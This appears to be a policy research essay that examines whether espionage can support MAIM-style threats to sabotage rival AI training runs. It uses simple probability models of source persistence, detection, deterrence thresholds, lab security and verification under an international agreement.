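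The same difficulty affects their account of everyday Chinese cyber espionage. It seems to happen when the stakes are modest, and they suggest this is because China expected either low persistence or high stealth. Anyone who can choose the values for persistence and stealth afterward can make the model fit almost any decision. The model is better at showing which way each factor influences a decision than at predicting what a government will do.

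### When the stakes rise and the lab adapts

Treating stakes as random describes a single training run poorly. Axelrod and Iliev leave out stakes that depend on earlier events, though they accept that these would matter over very short intervals. The stakes rise as a run nears completion, because test results make its importance clearer and a rival has less time left to respond. The computation already done is a weaker reason for them to rise, because checkpoints limit how much of it an interruption can destroy. Interrupting the run achieves nothing once the lab has a finished model.

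Suppose the stakes of a 58-day run, about eight weeks, rise evenly from 1/8 in the first week to 1 in the eighth, then drop to zero. Acting always costs the rival its access, and P is now the chance that unused access survives one week. The expected gain from planning to act in week k is:

P^(k−1) × k/8

| Weekly persistence | Best week to act | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 6 | 0.33 |
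| 0.70 | 3 | 0.18 |

Low persistence still favors early action, but a rival with durable access now waits until the end. This is risky if the end date is uncertain. With a weekly persistence of 0.95 and a 30% chance that the run ends a week early, the expected gain from planning for week 8 falls to 0.49, compared with 0.64 for week 7.

The lab's own precautions could change the timing even more. Suppose weekly persistence is 0.95 until week 4, then falls to 0.70 because the lab realizes how good the model is and restricts access to the run. The best week to act moves from week 8 to week 4, with an expected gain of 0.43. A rival that foresaw the restrictions would have a reason to act before they began, with less evidence that the run was important. Labs therefore have a reason to protect promising runs from the start, or at least not to announce in advance when the protection will begin.

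A victim's response can also go well beyond closing the access the attacker used. In September 2010, during a dispute over a fishing captain Japan had detained, China stopped exporting rare earths, which are needed for electronics and cars. China supplied 97% of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved this leverage for something more important, because it would have lasted for years if unused and was very hard to use twice. Similarly, a lab that lost a training run to sabotage might start keeping spare chips at several sites, which would make later sabotage less effective regardless of who attempted it or how.

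### Losing sight of the run

A government that acts on a source's information can lose its view of a project when it most needs one. In the invented lab, suppose a rival has correct information on day 21 and disrupts the reinforcement learning run at Site A. The lab resumes the run at Site B, which makes the model 12 to 15 days late, so it should be ready between days 39 and 42. The rival now wants to know whether the run has resumed, where it is and when it will finish, none of which it can learn by observing from outside. Meanwhile, the lab is replacing passwords, renaming jobs, reviewing accounts and questioning everyone who knew about the move to Site A.

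Having several sources helps less than it seems, because one investigation can close them all. Suppose the rival has an engineer at the lab, another source at its cloud provider and an intrusion into its network, and each has a 30% chance of surviving the investigation. If these chances were independent, the rival would have a 66% chance of keeping at least one. Now suppose the lab has a 60% chance of overhauling everything and shutting out all three, and otherwise each independently has a 75% chance of surviving. Each source still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of keeping at least one falls to 39%. Similarly, Microsoft shut the Exchange Online intruders out of all their victims' mailboxes after one victim raised the alarm.

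A surviving source would also be less useful. If the lab starts moving its work more often, so that a schedule lasts one week on average instead of four, the chance that a ten-day-old report is still accurate drops from 70% to 24%. An engineer who used to see every job may now see only his own.

Silence also becomes hard to interpret. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 70% chance that the lab has resumed the run. With its old access, it would have had a 90% chance of hearing about a restart, so hearing nothing would lower its estimate to 19%. If there is only a 39% chance that it still has any access, hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to 60%. Officials who don't notice the difference may take the silence as proof that the sabotage worked. Others, remembering how quickly labs can restart from a checkpoint, may assume the run has resumed and want to strike again at a site that is no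 longer running anything important.

### Whether one use could be enough

A government might reply that it doesn't need to keep its access. If a single disruption removed the danger, there would be no later training run to watch, so losing the source would hardly matter. On this view, a source inside a lab is like a double agent saved for the one deception that decides a campaign.

The strength of this reply depends on how much time the disruption gains and how much the government needs. In the invented lab, the delay is 12 to 15 days. That could be enough if the government's own lab is ten days from the same result, or if two governments are about to sign an agreement that would stop the run. If the government needs 90 days, it would have to cause six to eight such delays. Causing six through the same access requires that access to survive the first five. The chance of this is about 0.03%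 with a stealth of 0.2, and only 17% even with a stealth of 0.7.

More destructive action could cause a longer delay, but the lab would still know its method and could try again. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran by about six months, and Iran seems to have repaired the damaged centrifuges within two months of the attack. That delay would matter far more in a close AI race than it did against a slow enrichment program, so using a source's information even once could be worthwhile. The government would still need to find out whether the delay had been long enough, probably without the source that had told it where to act.

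## Can espionage support a threat to disable a rival's training run?

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project would rather not have to do it. Under MAIM, the threat should work because the project's leaders expect foreign spies to notice a bid for dominance while saboteurs can still stop it. That expectation depends on six premises:

1. The government can gain access to the project.
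2. The access identifies the run that matters.
3. The information arrives in time.
4. The government's leaders trust the information enough to act.
5. The access lasts until they decide.
6. The rival doesn't mistake the spying for an attack.

The idea of threatening to disable a rival's AI project is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins with a 2023 op-ed in which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that its members should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Like MAIM, his proposal assumed that countries could monitor one another's AI progress and interrupt it before anyone built a system smarter than humans.

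### Getting in and finding the right run

States can probably get into AI labs. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that security at most labs was "remarkably lax". Labs have tightened security since, but intruders and disloyal insiders have kept turning up at AI companies and their suppliers. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that frontier projects may eventually use so many AI systems to fix bugs that even a state's top-priority operations would struggle to get in.

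Access may also be unequal. Jason Ross Arnold criticized MAIM's reliance on observation in an August 2025 article for AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. He thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese companies' openly published models make up for some of the lost information, but they show what a lab has finished rather than what it is training. If Arnold is right, China could watch American projects better than the United States could watch China's, and the threat would mainly restrain the Americans.

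Arnold also objects that MAIM's supporters concentrate on chips, computing power and data centers, when a new algorithm, model design or way of using data could matter as much. His main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025. This objection applies more to satellites than to human sources, since a researcher can describe a new algorithm. But Arnold adds that at least a dozen American labs are developing frontier models, many at several sites, so a spy service could have excellent sources in one lab and miss a breakthrough at another.

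Hendrycks and Khoja would have spies look for a fairly specific activity, fully automated AI research, instead of a particular model.

A lab might develop dangerous AI too gradually for anyone to notice, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. For example, if a lab automated 70% of its research by spring, 80% by summer and 90% by autumn, no single step would look like the moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney add that even a rival that could see everything might be unable to judge how dangerous the AI was.

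### Whether the warning comes in time

Arnold doubts that spies could keep up with a sudden breakthrough. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years.

Human sources would be useful during a breakthrough that lasts six months, but nearly useless during one that lasts two weeks. A source who reports every 40 days would send four or five reports in six months, but has only a 35% chance of sending one in a given two weeks.

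Slower progress causes a different problem. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields. Spies would then have plenty of time, but there might be no decisive training run to find. MAIM therefore works best when AI progresses at an intermediate speed. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, makes a similar point about China, which might miss a very fast American advance and might not need to fear a very slow one.

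### Whether leaders would act on it

RAND published the most direct criticism of this premise in March 2025, a few days after the MAIM paper appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that it would be very hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the critical point. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and misperceptions would become more likely. Mazarr restates the argument in his own essay, where he finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress good enough to justify starting a war.

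However, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with mild sabotage rather than war, and to escalate only if the rival continues. The rival would also learn from the early steps that it had crossed a line. Leaders could reasonably take these steps on weaker evidence than they would need for war.

But mild sabotage also achieves less, as with the two-week delay at the invented lab. For anything much more destructive, a government would need the kind of certainty that Mazarr thinks it won't have.

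### Whether access survives the threat

Some intrusions have lasted for months or years, so a government could well keep its access even if it takes a long time to decide whether to act. A public threat makes this less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tell each other which activities would provoke sabotage. If a lab learns that its rivals are watching for fully automated research, it will know to hide that project most carefully. The threat may still be worth making, but the government should expect its sources to become less useful soon afterward.

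A threat also makes spying look more dangerous. Governments mostly tolerate ordinary spying. Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other some leeway to spy during the Cold War, but that botched spy missions still nearly led to dangerous escalation.

In the earlier example of an intruder whose account could cancel jobs, the discovery raised the lab's estimate of the probability of sabotage from 5% to 9%. Suppose the intruder's government has publicly threatened to sabotage AI projects, so the lab starts at 30%. The same discovery would raise its estimate to 44%. The higher estimate could matter a great deal because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Reading a scheduler does no such damage, but officials who believed that sabotage had begun might respond before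 they knew how far it would go.

### What the premises yield together

Suppose each of the five premises about information (access, identification, timing, trust and lasting access) has a 70% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

If the rival must also not mistake the spying for an attack, and the probability of that is also 70%, the overall probability falls to 12%. The result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each premise. Five premises at 90% each give 59%, and five at 50% give 3%.

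The five premises aren't independent, because a lab with careless security is likely to be easy to enter, easy to understand and slow to discover an intruder. Suppose each premise has a 90% chance of being true for a careless lab and a 50% chance for a careful one, and the target is equally likely to be either. Each premise then has a 70% chance overall, and the chance that all five are true is 31%, compared with 17% if they were independent.

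Other links between the premises reduce the total. Leaders who wait for a second source before they trust a report may lose the access they need to act on it. In the earlier Bayes example, a second independent report raised the probability that a site hosted the decisive run from 30% to 77%. If that report takes three weeks to arrive and access has an 85% chance of surviving each week, the original access has only a 61% chance of lasting until then.

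If we know only that each premise has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from zero to 70%. It would be 70% if they were always true or false together, and zero if at least one was false in every case. The calculation is still a useful warning to anyone who concludes that the whole argument is plausible because each premise is.

A government also needs less information if it attacks more crudely. It can cut the power to every large data center in a region knowing only their locations, which stay accurate for years. Poor intelligence might therefore lead a frightened government to do more damage, though a less frightened one would do nothing.

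### Delaney's 25%

Delaney reviewed the debate after Hendrycks and Khoja had replied to their critics. He multiplied three probabilities to estimate the chance that MAIM would work in practice, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
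| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These probabilities concern what China would believe, what it would do and how the United States would respond, not whether espionage works. Each one assumes that the claims above it are true, so multiplying them is correct even if the claims are related.

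Espionage matters to the first two claims. Delaney thinks China can track American projects, partly because he doubts that American labs will be secure enough to prevent it. He also thinks that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is far harder than spying on its development. A Chinese official could have a copy of the training schedule and still not believe that the model would threaten China.

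Delaney's 60% estimate for a six-month delay seems high if China has to rely on precise sabotage. If sabotage required all five premises about information to be true, and each had an independent 70% chance, it would have at most a 17% chance of causing the delay. But the actions he lists range from cyberattacks to missile strikes and even nuclear explosions high above the United States, which could damage electronics across the country. The most extreme of these require hardly any information about a particular run. He considers them much less likely than cyberattacks, so his estimate depends on how much China could achieve with the milder options.

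The figures are one researcher's judgment. In comments on his review, one reader put the first probability at about 90%. Another was much more skeptical than Delaney and doubted that Chinese leaders would be sure enough of the danger to risk a war.

### Whether a plausible risk of discovery is enough

Deterrence may not need reliable espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it works by changing how a rival sees its risks, so a threat can be effective even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. They mention that American generals have suggested responding with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The generals haven't specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.

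In that example only the response is uncertain, whereas with an AI project detection is uncertain too. The victim of a blackout knows something has happened, but a rival has to discover a secret training run before it can respond. Tax audits may be a closer comparison, since authorities check only a small share of returns, yet the risk of an audit still persuades many people to be honest.

A simple model shows how large the risk has to be. Let q be the probability that a rival discovers and stops a bid for dominance, G the gain if the bid succeeds, and L the loss if the rival stops it, compared with never having tried. The bid is not worth making when:

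q > G / (G + L)

If L is four times G, a 20% risk is enough. The 17% calculated above would fall just short, even if a government with the information always acted and succeeded. If three foreign governments each had an independent 17% chance, the combined risk would be about 42%.

Rehman and his colleagues doubt that L is so large. They argue that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. If so, L is close to zero, and only near-certain discovery would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend heavily to protect its project and might choose less dangerous research methods. Sabotage could also lead to a wider conflict, which would make L much larger.

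Arnold's concern about false alarms matters here too. The formula assumes that a state that makes no bid is safe. Let r be the probability that a rival mistakenly sabotages a harmless project, at the same cost L. The bid is then not worth making only when:

(1 − q) × G < (q − r) × L

Suppose again that L is four times G and q is 30%. The threat deters the bid if there are no false alarms, but not if r is 20%, because restraint then provides too little protection. A plausible risk of discovery can therefore deter the bid, but only if spies can tell a dangerous project from a harmless one reasonably well.

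Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. This is partly fair, since a government that couldn't see a rival's project would be nervous under any policy. But it doesn't refute Arnold's main point, because under MAIM nervous governments are supposed to prepare sabotage. A supporter commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article accepted that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thought this wasn't yet a problem because labs had "terrible security" and there were few frontier data centers.

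### How much a lab should hide

If MAIM depends on poor security, better security could make the world more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Delaney lists a policy that follows from this, in which people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence could oppose raising labs to the fifth and highest security level, so that rivals can see more and have milder ways to intervene.

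Others draw the opposite conclusion. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States protects its AI projects, makes their progress hard to judge and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear limits. Mazarr would hide, disperse and protect AI facilities so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. He also wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's programs. China would presumably want the same advantages, and if both countries hid their programs better, each would know less about the other's.

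The effect of secrecy depends on what a rival assumes when it can't see a project. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden project is a bid for dominance. If it would attack at any chance above 15%, secrecy provokes an attack that is unnecessary four times out of five. If it would attack only above 25%, secrecy protects the project even when it is a real bid. Mazarr finds that neither American nor Chinese leaders seem to expect a sudden strategic defeat, so governments are probably closer to the second case now, though a serious scare could change that quickly.

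The obvious risk of weak security is theft. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Delaney observes that theft might reduce the pressure for sabotage, because a country that can copy its rival's best model has less reason to fear falling far behind. It would still need enough chips to use the model. A lab also can't leave a security gap that only one foreign government can use. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that widely available AI could help rogue actors carry out cyberattacks or create dangerous viruses.

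Some protection against sabotage doesn't require secrecy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. A lab with spare chips and recent checkpoints at several sites could recover from an attack even if its rival knew where they all were. That would weaken a threat based on espionage without preventing the rival from learning what the lab was doing.

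A lab could also guard its weights closely while its government tells rivals about major runs. This seems better than poor security, which lets intruders choose what to take. But rivals have little reason to believe the government unless they can check what it says.

### Using the same sources to check an agreement

Under an agreement on AI, evidence from human sources and intercepted messages would not need to be as conclusive, because the first response to a worrying report could be a question or an inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. A source would then need to report only how large a run was, which somebody at the lab knows, rather than judge whether it was decisive, which even the lab may not know.

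The proposal also reduces the need for spies to give quick warning. At the chip speed used earlier, 50,000 chips would reach the 10^24 limit in about 14 hours, far too quickly for a spy to warn anyone. The agreement would therefore monitor big clusters constantly and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside them. A hidden group of 1,000 chips would take about a month to reach the limit, and 16 chips would take about five years. Intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspectors would help find hidden clusters.

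A weak report is more useful in such a system. Suppose one source raises the probability of a violation to 30%, as in the Bayes example. That would be weak grounds for sabotage but a good reason to send inspectors. If inspectors find 80% of real violations and wrongly report a violation in 2% of innocent cases, a positive finding raises the probability to about 94%, and finding nothing lowers it to about 8%. Scher makes the same point about polygraphs, which are unreliable but could still prompt further investigation.

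Inspections can also protect the source. If inspectors visit 20 sites a year at random and add one because of a source's report, the country can't easily tell which visit the report prompted. If it refuses to let them in, the refusal counts as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already presume a violation when a state won't cooperate.

National intelligence services can work without the other side's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from these services. They would leave spying to the national services, which have decades of experience, because allowing an international agency to spy would expose its members to new risks. Countries with weak services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, but a third country may be unable to check what a spy service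 tells it.

Scher puts whistleblowers first among eight ways to find or prevent secret projects, just ahead of intelligence gathering. He would model their rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues would let employees confidentially see some of what their employer had declared and meet inspectors regularly. If everyone attends these meetings, attending doesn't mark an employee as an informer.

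People could report some cheating that technical monitoring misses. A state might hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience with this, and any of their staff could report the job. Anyone who tampers with monitoring equipment may also need help from skilled engineers, who could report it too.

Proving that nothing is hidden is harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a secret project, and whistleblowers would have a 60% chance of exposing it. If none come forward, the probability falls to about 4%. If interviews and human intelligence each had an independent 60% chance as well, and all three methods found nothing, it would fall below 1%. But a state could give the project to a small, carefully chosen team and watch its members closely, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge could weaken all the methods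 that depend on people. If the three methods always succeeded or failed together as a result, finding nothing with all three would lower the probability only to about 4%, the same as with whistleblowers alone.

Governments may also be slow to use the powers that an agreement gives them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal. Scher notes that no country has ever done so. One reason may be that a wrong accusation is embarrassing. With AI, the accused would also suspect that the accuser wanted to see its technology, and a planted report could be used to get that access. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to an agreed list of subjects, which would reduce this risk but also let a violator prepare.

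The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) doubts that such agreements suit AI. It argues that arms control works by counting weapons and limiting their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. This objection is serious for limits on what AI can do, but less so for limits on chips or training operations, which inspectors can at least try to count.

An agreement could make some spying more acceptable. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to monitor the other by "national technical means" and prohibited interference with that monitoring. The term mainly refers to satellites and other remote sensors, so a government that caught a foreign spy in a lab would still regard the spying as a hostile act. It would find intrusions into a cluster especially hard to tolerate, because the intruder might be able to disrupt the work it was supposed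 to be checking.

The agreement would not remove the threat of force either, because the 2025 draft allows its members to disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Evidence from spies could therefore still lead to sabotage, though normally after other countries had asked questions and inspectors had tried to visit. Hendrycks and Khoja think states are unlikely to accept such checks unless the threat of sabotage comes first. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China begin by promising not to attack each other's AI projects, although he admits that neither trusts the other enough for promises alone to work.
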